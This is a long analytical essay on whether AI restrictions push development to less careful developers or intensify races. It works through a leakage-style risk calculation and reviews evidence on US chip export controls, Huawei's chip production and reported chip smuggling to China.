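# Whether AI restrictions push development to less careful developers or intensify races

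## What the displacement claim says and how it can be tested

Restrictions on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are rules, controls or voluntary commitments that limit who may build or use it, or how fast. The United States controls exports of the most powerful AI chips, the European Union and some American states have passed AI laws, and a few developers have voluntarily held back models or training runs. Licences for the largest projects, an industry-wide American slowdown and an international halt have so far only been proposed. A common objection to restrictions, the displacement claim, is that they stop only the developers who obey them, while the work continues in rival firms, rival states or secret projects that take less care. The world would then be no safer and perhaps in more danger.

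OpenAI put one version of the claim to the White House in March 2025, in a submission on the government's planned AI strategy. OpenAI (2025) listed among China's advantages the "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws. The phrase usually means moving a business to wherever the rules are lightest, but OpenAI used it to argue that the laws would slow American companies while barely affecting Chinese ones, because states can enforce them more easily on American companies. The same document asked for federal relief from state AI bills, of which OpenAI counted 781, so the company had a commercial interest in the argument. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the wider belief that a nation must give up oversight to win the race.

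Firms that ask for more caution also make the displacement argument. In June 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that help design their successors. It proposed a coordinated way to pause. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company warned that a slowdown without coordination could let the "least cautious" players catch up.

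### What AI work needs, and how it travels

Whether AI work can move elsewhere depends on what it needs. Developers train large models on AI chips, processors that do many simple calculations in parallel. Nvidia designs the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A model's quality depends mainly on its training compute, as Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* explained in November 2025. The essay estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China and that this gave it a lead of one to two years.

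OpenAI's submission described a model's intelligence as roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which means that each equal step up in intelligence takes a multiple of the resources needed for the step before. A developer that loses half its chips therefore loses much less than half its capability. Developers also now get better answers by letting a finished model compute for longer, and a rule that counts only training operations doesn't cover that computation.

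Knowledge is harder to control than chips, which customs officers can count. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so a laboratory with few chips can recover some of what a richer laboratory paid to discover. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses "drafting", the cycling term for riding in a leader's slipstream, to cover all the ways a follower gains from a leader's work: distillation, published ideas, training data that gets cheaper after a few months, and theft. Open-weight models spread capability even more simply. Their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, and no later law can recall the copies.

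AI work can move to another country even when no people or machines do, unlike cement production, which moves when a plant closes in one country and another opens elsewhere. But developers who build on a leader's work depend on that leader's progress, so a restriction that slows the leader may slow them too.

### Four premises

The claim breaks into four premises, and it needs all of them:

1. The restriction binds mainly careful developers.
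2. Other developers then do more, or come to lead, because of it.
3. Those others are less careful.
4. The risk they add exceeds the risk that the restriction removed.

One premise of the displacement claim is that restrictions mainly slow careful developers. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* relays an argument for this from the blogger Scott Alexander, that safety campaigners have most influence in the United States and with the friendliest companies, so those are the ones they would slow. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, worried that badly designed regulation would work as an "honor system", in which people who worry about the risks leave AI development and people who worry less race ahead. The premise fits voluntary pauses best, because developers can choose not to comply. When Anthropic postponed a major training run in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei,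 argued that only legislation would secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A law enforced with inspections and fines also binds careless developers, at least within the country that passes it. The premise doesn't fit American chip controls at all, because they target a rival.

The premise that other developers are less careful usually gets the least supporting argument. Even news reports that rely on it tend to state it only in an adjective. Fortune (2026), for example, reported experts' view that a company slowing down alone would cede ground to "less cautious rivals". That may well be true of some rivals, but it needs evidence about particular ones. The effect of displacement is very different if development moves to an equally careful developer.

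The next step is to compare the risk a restriction adds with the risk it removes. A restriction backfires when it leaves total risk higher than it would have been otherwise, and some displacement is not enough to show that. Anthropic made a conditional claim in its essay, which Dawn summarised as saying that uncoordinated slowdowns "could backfire" if less cautious developers kept advancing.

Karnofsky accepts most of the mechanism but still rejects the conclusion. He expected a pause in some countries to send many researchers elsewhere, but he thought an American law against training runs larger than any at the time would probably be good because of the signal it would send abroad. He thought so even if enforcement was weak at first and no international agreement was yet in sight. He judged that a pause would be bad if it was imposed by an executive order that the next president would probably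 cancel and was enforced patchily. He held both views with low confidence, and he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His two verdicts differ because the restrictions are designed differently, a distinction that a general claim about "pauses" hides.

### Displacement, loss of lead and race intensification

"Displacement" can refer to three different effects, each of which requires different evidence. Suppose a law stops a California laboratory from training its next model.

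Displacement proper happens if the law causes the work to move elsewhere, for example if the researchers take jobs abroad or investors put the same money into a foreign competitor. The evidence would be people, capital or computing power turning up in new places.

Loss of lead requires no such movement. A foreign laboratory carries on as before and passes the Californian one, which has stopped. This changes the frontier gap, the time by which one country's or group's best models trail the best models anywhere. OpenAI's complaint about state laws concerns loss of lead. So does the fear of ceding the frontier to China by slowing alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) attributed to American laboratories and policymakers.

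Race intensification is a change in how rivals behave. For example, a foreign laboratory sees an opportunity and doubles its budget or skips a month of safety tests. The danger might therefore rise even if the total amount of AI work falls.

People easily confuse these claims. R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, a reply to the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause, warned that a unilateral halt might erode democracies' advantages over China, which is a loss of lead. Its next example was the Soviet Union, which ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them. That example concerns cheating on an agreement rather than a unilateral halt.

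Who receives the work also depends on the restriction. If one company pauses, the work would most obviously go to a competitor under the same laws. A national law might push it to a rival state or to a permissive jurisdiction that wants the investment. It might also lead to illegal laboratories at home that rent hardware abroad over the internet. Under an international halt, the worry is clandestine projects, hidden from regulators or from the other parties to the agreement. Anthropic wanted verification so that nobody could use a coordinated slowdown "to jump ahead in secret". Chip controls might also lead to indigenization, where the target country replaces imported chips and chipmaking tools with its own.

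### The accounting

People have argued about displacement in climate policy for decades. When one country taxes carbon, some of its factories' output moves to countries that don't, which economists call leakage. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate panel, defined leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that act, divided by the reduction inside them. The AI equivalent is the share of the stopped work that reappears elsewhere. At 100%, the restriction has only moved the work, and above 100%, it has caused more work elsewhere than it stopped.

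Call the stopped work A and the leakage rate L. Then:

change in risk = (L × A × risk per unit elsewhere) − (A × risk per unit at home)

In a hypothetical example, a restriction stops 40 units of work at home, each carrying 1 unit of risk. Developers elsewhere take on 30% of that work, or 12 units, each carrying 2 units of risk. The restriction removes 40 units of risk at home and adds 24 elsewhere, so total risk falls by 16 units.

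| Leakage rate | Work elsewhere | Risk elsewhere | Risk at home | Change in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10% | −4 | −8 | −40 | −48 |
| 30% | +12 | +24 | −40 | −16 |
| 50% | +20 | +40 | −40 | 0 |
| 80% | +32 | +64 | −40 | +24 |
| 120% | +48 | +96 | −40 | +56 |

The restriction backfires in this way only if leakage exceeds a break-even rate, which is the risk per unit of work at home divided by the risk per unit elsewhere. If the developers who pick up the work are twice as dangerous as those who stopped, the break-even rate is 50%. If they are five times as dangerous, it is 20%, and if they are just as careful, it is 100%. The rate is higher still if the restriction falls on the more dangerous side, as supporters of chip controls believe theirs does. For example, it is 200% if the restricted party is twice as risky as whoever picks up the work.

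Fowlie (2008), in *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, worked out the same condition for pollution. Partial regulation can leave emissions higher than no regulation would if the regulated producers are the cleaner ones, but it can outperform a rule that covers everybody if they are the dirtier ones. In her simulation of California's electricity market, a scheme that exempted out-of-state producers still reduced emissions, but by only about a third as much as a complete scheme and at more than twice the cost per ton.

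*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) collects 25 modelling studies, whose estimated leakage rates range from −8% to 90% and average 27%. If AI work leaked at that average rate, the developers who took it up would have to be about 3.7 times as dangerous as the restricted ones before a restriction backfired. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because model weights cross borders more easily than steel does. The effect of wider coverage may carry over better to AI. Estimated leakage fell by nearly five percentage points for each extra ten percentage points of world emissions under the scheme. Chen and colleagues also cite a model by Paroussos and colleagues in which one channel of leakage from European policy drops from 28% to 3% once China joins.

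In carbon models, leakage can fall below zero when cleaner technology spreads to countries with no carbon rule. In AI, this could happen if the leader stops and the followers, with less to copy, produce less than they otherwise would have. The first row of the table shows this case.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula treats risk as a quantity that comes in equal units, like tons of carbon, but much of the worry about advanced AI is about which developer gets there first. If the main danger comes from the first system able to do something catastrophic, then who builds it and how they work matter more than the total amount of AI development in the world. Suppose the leading developer is seven months ahead and pauses for ten months, while its rival continues at the same pace. Leakage is zero, so the formula counts the pause as a pure gain, even though the rival is now three months ahead.

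The time that a restriction gains is also missing, and it mostly counts against the displacement claim. In Anthropic's essay, the purpose of a pause is to let "societal structures and alignment research" keep up, alignment being the work of making AI systems act on human values and intentions. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without halting development, has the same purpose. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* quotes Amodei describing it as slowing "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". If the time leads to better safeguards and others adopt them, risk per unit falls everywhere, including at the rival's laboratory.

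A lead can provide time for safety work. Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa* reports a 2025 interview in which Amodei proposed using export controls to keep the United States two years ahead of China and devoting part of that lead to safety. He feared that if the two countries were level, nothing would stop either from pushing on. On this view, losing some of the lead is an intended part of a slowdown, and it becomes a failure only if the lead runs out before the safety work is done. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, notes that Amodei treats America's lead as the limit on how far democratic countries can slow down.

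Race intensification needs another term in the calculation because it raises the danger of work that was already going on. Suppose that, in the example with 30% leakage, rivals already have 40 units of work under way, and the restriction makes them hurry, raising their risk per unit from 2 to 2.5. The 12 displaced units then carry 30 units of risk instead of 24, and the existing work carries 20 more than before. Since the restriction removes 40 units of risk at home, total risk rises by 10. A restriction can therefore backfire with modest leakage if it frightens or tempts rivals enough, and researchers could not detect this from evidence about where the work went.

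The sum also includes only dangers. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that for people now alive even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Someone who agrees could oppose a slowdown even if it caused no leakage. That objection is separate from the displacement claim, and evidence of displacement shouldn't count in its favor.

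### The missing comparison

Measuring each effect of a restriction requires comparing the world with the restriction to the world without it, and only one of the two can be observed. If Chinese firms build more chips after an American export control, they would have built some of the additional chips anyway, but a before-and-after comparison attributes them all to the control. Similarly, if a rival overtakes a company that paused, it might have done so without the pause.

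If American developers slowed down, the effect on their lead over Chinese developers would depend on how much Chinese progress relies on American advances. If Chinese progress is independent, the gap would shrink each month, but if it depends on American advances, Chinese developers would slow down too. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, puts the current gap at about seven months on average, by date of public release. ChinaTalk adds perhaps two more, since American laboratories often hold their best models internally for months. It uses an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's advantage in computing power alone should give a lead of about 13 months and that distillation removes about half of that lead. The observed gap is consistent with both explanations, so distinguishing between them requires an estimate of how large the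 gap would be without distillation, and ChinaTalk admits that the evidence for this is scarce.

Alexander, who had earlier worried about an arms race, concluded in his 2025 essay that safety rules would affect the American lead so little that it was uncertain whether they would lengthen or shorten it. An effect that small would be nearly impossible to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in the industry.

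Carbon economists have studied this problem for much longer. Models made in advance usually predict more leakage than later studies find, according to Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*. But the later studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed did find investment moving away from the European and Chinese emissions trading schemes, while results on traded goods were mixed. For AI restrictions already in force, the useful evidence is whatever helps establish what would have happened without them, such as plans a rival published before the rule took effect or similar firms it didn't cover. No such evidence exists for a proposed halt, so any leakage rate given for one is a forecast.

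## United States chip controls and China's chip industry

American controls on chip exports to China have been in force long enough to produce evidence of their effects, unlike most other AI restrictions. The usual objection is that, because they target a rival, they push China to make its own chips sooner and so build an industry that Washington can't control. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, argued along these lines for years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei chairman thanks the US for export restrictions on chips*. He had a commercial interest in the argument, but the prediction is still worth testing. The controls have kept some foreign computing power out of China and have probably led Chinese firms to make more of their own. Their net effect on China's computing power depends on which amount is larger.

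### From Huawei's listing to the end of H200 sales

The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019. Huawei, then mainly a maker of phones and telecommunications equipment, now designs China's leading AI chips. In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed broader controls, barring exports to China of equipment for making advanced chips and of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, lists the aims of the 2022 controls: to deny China high-end chips for AI, to stop it from making such chips itself, and to stop it from developing its own chipmaking tools. Washington tightened the rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024, when it added advanced memory, and allies adopted similar controls.

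Nvidia responded with weaker chips that met the rules. In 2025, the second Trump administration banned those as well, which led Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion. Later that year, the administration let Nvidia sell the H20, a cut-down version of the H200. In December 2025, Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 itself. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire put the H200's processing power at more than six times the H20's.

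The formal rule of January 2026 attached conditions, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Exporters could send China no more than half the quantity they shipped to American customers. The chips had to pass independent tests in the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff on them. By then, Beijing was pressing Chinese companies not to buy them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that Nvidia said on November 17, 2026, that it had stopped these shipments. American rules still bar its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips from China.

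### Chips, tools and memory

A ban on finished AI chips, also called accelerators, immediately cuts China's access to computing power. Controls on chipmaking tools and memory work more slowly, by limiting what China can make to replace those imports.

The most important tools are lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which prints the finest patterns, and China can't buy them. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to expose the same layer several times with older machines, which is slower, costlier and riskier. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million.

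A designer can compensate with a larger piece of silicon, but larger pieces are more likely to be defective. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the yield, meaning the share of usable chips, falls exponentially as chip area grows. Epoch assumes a yield of 70% for a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. An AI chip of 800 square millimetres is 5.8 times as large, so its yield would be 0.7 to the power of 5.8, or about 12%. Huawei seems to be limiting the size of its pieces for this reason. Its 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, and each piece in its successor, the Ascend 950, is only about 400 square millimetres.

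High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Without it, data would reach the processor too slowly, and much of an AI chip's computing power would go unused. The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron dominate the market. HBM is now the main limit on Huawei's production, according to Epoch.

These controls both help and hinder China's effort to make its own chips. A new chipmaker needs customers who will tolerate its early products, and a ban on foreign chips gives Chinese chipmakers those customers. Their purchases fund the next generation of chips, their complaints show engineers what to fix, and the foreign threat gives the government a reason to spend more. Software benefits in the same way. Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, improved because leading AI companies pushed it to its limits for years, and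 Epoch thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei's platform, CANN. Huawei's technology still needs a lot of work. When DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete the run.

The Institute for Progress argued against selling China a reduced Blackwell chip on the grounds that controls on chipmaking tools, not a lack of customers, hold back Chinese production. If that is right, the objection that controls push China to make its own chips would be much stronger against a ban on finished chips alone than against one that also covered tools. A government that withheld the chips but sold the tools would give Chinese manufacturers both the customers and the means to serve them.

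### Evidence that the controls sped things up

China wanted to make its own chips long before 2022. Its government began its most ambitious programme for the industry in 2014 and 2015, and public spending since then is estimated at $150 billion. The goal was for domestic firms to supply 70% of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they reached about 30%.

Supporters of the controls can point out that China would have kept spending on its chip industry without any push from Washington. Critics can reply that China had spent for years with poor results, which improved only after the controls. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* makes the critics' argument. Chinese companies had resisted official pressure to buy domestic chips because foreign ones generally performed better, and demand for domestic chipmaking equipment was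 low too. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15% of their home market before the controls, 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, above the official target of 30%. CSIS concludes that the fear of losing foreign supplies led Chinese companies to buy domestic products after decades of industrial policy had failed to persuade them.

The timing fits, but the figures are weak evidence about AI chips. CSIS thinks the gains probably reflect tools for older types of chips, which AI developers don't need. It also cites a projection that Chinese firms will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026, but this share can mislead because it rises when imports fall, even if domestic firms make no more chips. For example, if a country imports 90 chips and makes 10, the domestic share is 10%. If a ban then cuts imports to 10, the domestic share rises to 50%, but the country has 20 chips instead of 100.

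Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, has said that the company wouldn't have developed LogicFolding, its technique for stacking layers of processor circuits, without American pressure. He thanked the United States for "enabling our country's semiconductor industry chain to truly grow", Tom's Hardware reported. Huawei gains when its customers can't buy from Nvidia, and it would also like Washington to believe the controls are futile. Chinese buyers describe the effects differently. When the United States moved in November 2026 to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

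LogicFolding, Huawei's chip-stacking technique, is still decent evidence that the controls redirected Chinese research. It lets Huawei fit more transistors into the same area without EUV machines, and the United States doesn't restrict most of the bonding tools it requires. Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, got about 27% of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips made on a much finer process.

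Huawei has also begun to get the customer feedback that CANN needs. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with software tuned for Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers had worked with DeepSeek before the release, and DeepSeek did not give Nvidia the same early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). So far the cooperation seems to go furthest in inference, which is running finished models for users. TechNode (2026) relays a report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia for inference and has no current plans to train models on them. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

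According to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, reported a profit of 132 billion yuan ($19.6 billion) for the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of 5.3 billion yuan in the same period of 2025. The profit came from conventional memory at a time of high prices, so the AI controls probably explain little of it. CXMT could use the money to pay for HBM production, although its stock market prospectus lists no HBM project.

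### How much computing power China makes

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so comparing the companies by number of chips overstates Huawei's relative computing power. Epoch multiplied the number of chips by their performance and expressed the total in H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. It estimates that Huawei will increase production from 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026. It expects the 2026 chips to provide 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million from Nvidia's 5.9 million chips.

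| Scenario in Epoch's estimates | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, memory from all sources | 880,000 | under 4% |
| 2028, Chinese-made HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% |
| 2028, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese memory | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

McGuire had reached similar figures in December 2025. Even assuming that Huawei would make twice as many chips as the highest public estimates, he calculated that it would have only 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both forecasts rely on the two companies' published roadmaps, so they could share an error. Huawei has since moved the first version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, forward to early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. Epoch estimates that Huawei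 accounts for about 80% of domestic AI computing power, so adding the other Chinese firms would raise the country's total to roughly 5% of Nvidia's.

Much of Huawei's recent growth relied on foreign silicon and memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025. The Decoder's *Huawei’s AI chip production reportedly faces a critical shortage of high-bandwidth memory* explains that these chips drew on more than 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon that Huawei had got from TSMC in Taiwan by evading the controls. Chinese firms had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Comparing Huawei's shipments before and after the controls therefore counts a good deal of Taiwanese silicon and Korean memory as Chinese progress. Epoch estimates that even in 2026, about 510,000 of the 1.5 million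 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, another 750,000 use slower memory in place of HBM, and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM.

The stockpile of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) should run out in 2026, and then Chinese memory makers will have to fill the gap. Making the processors looks like less of a problem. SemiAnalysis conservatively put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of dies a year for Ascend processors if Huawei got all of it. But the memory maker CXMT decided to start making HBM3E, an advanced generation of HBM, with a yield of only 20 to 30%, against about 70% at SK Hynix, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. Meanwhile, Huawei and three other Chinese chip designers raised their prices by 20 to 50%, as companies with a guaranteed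 market can do even when a memory shortage keeps them from making many more chips.

China's installed computing power reflects the chip shortage. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, and Epoch AI found that this share had fallen over time. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and company disclosures that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

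China's small share may have causes other than the controls, since American companies also invest far more in data centres. But McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls, and Chinese companies have paid smugglers for banned chips. It is therefore hard to believe that they would have bought so few chips if they could have bought them freely.

### Studies of the controls' effects

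Economists have tried to isolate the effect of the controls by comparing affected companies with unaffected ones. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change at affected firms after a control and subtracts the change at similar unaffected firms over the same period. If patents rose by 10% at the affected firms and by 25% at the others, the estimated effect is a loss of 15 percentage points, even though the affected firms patented more than before. Many of these studies use the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign firms that American companies need a licence to supply.

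The results for Chinese firms conflict. *Technological Decoupling* (2024), which uses patent applications and citations, found that American sanctions reduced the number and quality of targeted firms' patents, mainly because the firms worked less with American inventors. The effect was smaller for firms that already had many patents and for those in sectors close to the American technological level, so a company like Huawei may be among the least affected. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025), which uses 2017 to 2022 data on companies listed on China's domestic stock exchanges, found that firms applied for more patents and put more into research after they were added to the Entity List. The increase came mainly from firms facing stiff competition and high production costs.

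The studies may conflict partly because they use different measures. Firms can easily raise research budgets and patent applications when the government subsidizes self-reliance, and neither guarantees a better product. Citations are a somewhat better measure of quality, but the evidence on quality is also divided. A study of American controls on goods with military uses between 2007 and 2019 found that they led Chinese technology manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations", according to CEPA, a Washington policy institute. The US government also tends to list strategically important firms, which might have grown faster than their peers anyway.

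*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compared fields of technology instead of firms. In fields under American restrictions, patent applications in China by American applicants fell by 12 to 40% relative to other fields. Applications from local Chinese inventors did not decline significantly, but Chinese technology companies filed fewer patents abroad. The study's tentative explanation is that a shrinking American market gave these companies less reason to innovate.

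This evidence does not settle the argument about AI chips. Zhang and colleagues' data end in 2022, the year the broad chip controls began, and the data in the study of military goods end in 2019. A patent on a lithography part also does not show that a company can build a working machine. I would give more weight to Epoch's production estimates, although they are imprecise, because chip production is what is in dispute.

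The controls also cost American suppliers money, and critics fear that this will slow American research. According to CEPA, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study found that the controls reduced the market value of American firms by $130 billion, and that affected suppliers had less bank lending, lower profits and fewer jobs. The study found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital spending. *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) models a more extreme case, in which the United States and China stop trading chips entirely. American firms would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year. Chinese firms would gain about $9 billion, and South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms would gain about $62 billion between them.

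Lost sales do not necessarily reduce innovation, however. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* reports a study that found no impact from the recent controls. Nvidia, at least, still has ample money for research. It made a profit of $65.3 billion in the quarter to October 25, 2026, and licensed sales to China of its Hopper chips, which include the H200, brought in about 2% of its revenue.

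### What happened when Washington allowed the H200

By late 2025, some American officials had accepted part of the critics' case. They thought that selling China the H200 while withholding newer chips could slow its push for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. The decision to allow H200 sales became a rough test of the critics' case, because if the controls were driving China to make its own chips, relaxing them should have weakened that effort.

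China limited imports of US-approved Nvidia H200 chips despite a severe chip shortage. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported in May 2026 that the United States had licensed ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had yet to deliver any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Several large internet companies later received about 10,000 chips each. But around 600,000 sat in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong had roughly two-thirds of the total processing power of the chips Epoch expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

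Beijing may want independence in chips whatever Washington does. In 2024 it had reportedly told telecommunications operators to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027. IFP had also predicted that China would protect its chipmakers' home market with or without American sales. If so, the controls are less to blame for China's shift to domestic chips than critics claim.

But the experiment tested what happens when Washington relaxes controls after three years, while critics object to imposing them in the first place. Nvidia once held 95% of China's AI chip market, and Chinese officials had tried for decades to persuade companies not to buy foreign chips. The controls may have permanently persuaded those companies. The Chinese government also saw Washington ban the H20 and then allow it within a single year, which gives it reason not to let its AI industry depend on American permission.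 The chips also had to pass through the United States before reaching China, and Chinese officials reportedly feared they might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities.

Bargaining could also explain some of it. McGuire thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a ploy to obtain better chips. This explanation seems less convincing for the H200, a better chip than the H20, although Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell.

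Whichever explanation is right, the episode weakens the case for lifting the controls now. If the controls did speed up China's development of its own chips, that effect has already happened, and resuming chip sales didn't reverse it.

### When indigenization would outweigh the lost imports

Suppose controls keep 100 units of imported computing power out of China in a year, and Chinese firms make 20 units they wouldn't otherwise have made. The controls have sped up domestic chipmaking, as critics say, but China has 80 fewer units than it would have had without them. In the carbon comparison's terms, the leakage rate is 20%. China would end up with more computing power only if the extra domestic production exceeded the lost imports, which depends on how fast each grows.

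| Lost imports | Extra domestic production | First year in which China gains | Year in which it has made up the total shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 every year | 20 every year | never | never |
| 100 every year | 20, doubling yearly | year 4 | year 5 |
| 100, growing by half yearly | 20, doubling yearly | year 7 | year 8 |
| 100, doubling yearly | 20, doubling yearly | never | never |

The imports that Chinese production replaces would also have grown, because Nvidia keeps improving its chips and making more of them. Epoch's estimates imply that Nvidia's output will roughly double each year from 2026 to 2028. Critics tend to leave out this growth and picture the second row, in which Chinese production grows while those imports stay flat.

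For now, Huawei's chips provide too little computing power to offset a large loss of Nvidia chips. Huawei's entire output in 2026 equals 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even if none of those chips would exist without the controls, which nobody claims, China has still lost computing power if it would otherwise have bought more than 3.8% of Nvidia's output. If it would have bought 10%, it lost 2.3 million H100-equivalents and gained at most 880,000.

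By 2030, China could be getting more AI computing power each year than it would without the controls. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario, China's production of memory for AI chips grows eighteenfold from the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia should make almost 100 million in 2028. If its output then stopped growing and China would have bought a tenth of it, the lost imports would be about 10 million. China would then have more computing power than without the controls if they were responsible for most of Huawei's production. If China would have bought a fifth, it would still have less. Nvidia's output will probably keep growing, so the early 2030s look like the earliest plausible date for a net gain, which could easily come much later.

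A breakthrough in chipmaking tools would bring that date forward. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype EUV machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML machines, but Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to matter for production until after 2030. Beijing's import policy could matter sooner. If Beijing would have admitted only 10 units of foreign computing power without the controls, then the controls deprive China of 10 units instead of 100, and 20 extra domestic units would be enough to leave it with more computing power than it would otherwise have had. However, a government so determined to exclude foreign chips would probably have funded most of those 20 units even without the controls.

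Even if China ended up with more computing power, whether the controls had backfired would depend on what Chinese developers did with the chips and when the most dangerous systems arrived. If those systems arrive before 2030, China's chip shortage in the years before then matters most, and a strong Chinese chip industry in 2035 would come too late to offset it. If they arrive later, the United States may have used its leverage early and face a rival that no longer needs anything it could withhold.

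## Smuggled chips, rented computing power and Huawei's exports

Besides making their own chips, Chinese companies have got around the American controls by buying banned Nvidia chips from smugglers and renting access to others in data centres abroad. A separate worry is that countries short of American chips will buy Huawei's.

### How smuggled chips reach China

Chipmaking machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install, while chips are small and made by the million. CSIS therefore expects controls to work better on the machines than on the chips. Smugglers usually send servers through a country that American companies could export to without a licence.

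Prosecutors say Greg Lui, a California businessman arrested in October 2026, smuggled more than $300 million of AI hardware to China. He allegedly told manufacturers that the servers were for customers in Malaysia and Singapore, then had freight companies send them on to China. *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one order of 27 servers containing Nvidia H100 chips. The packing list gave Kuala Lumpur as the destination, but an alleged accomplice soon told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone to China.

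The largest case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. US authorities charged one of its co-founders in March 2026, and he pleaded not guilty, according to The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China*. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* reports that the accused allegedly used fake documents and dummy equipment to pass audits. The case involves $2.5 billion of servers, but the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips and described an Nvidia manager as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026).

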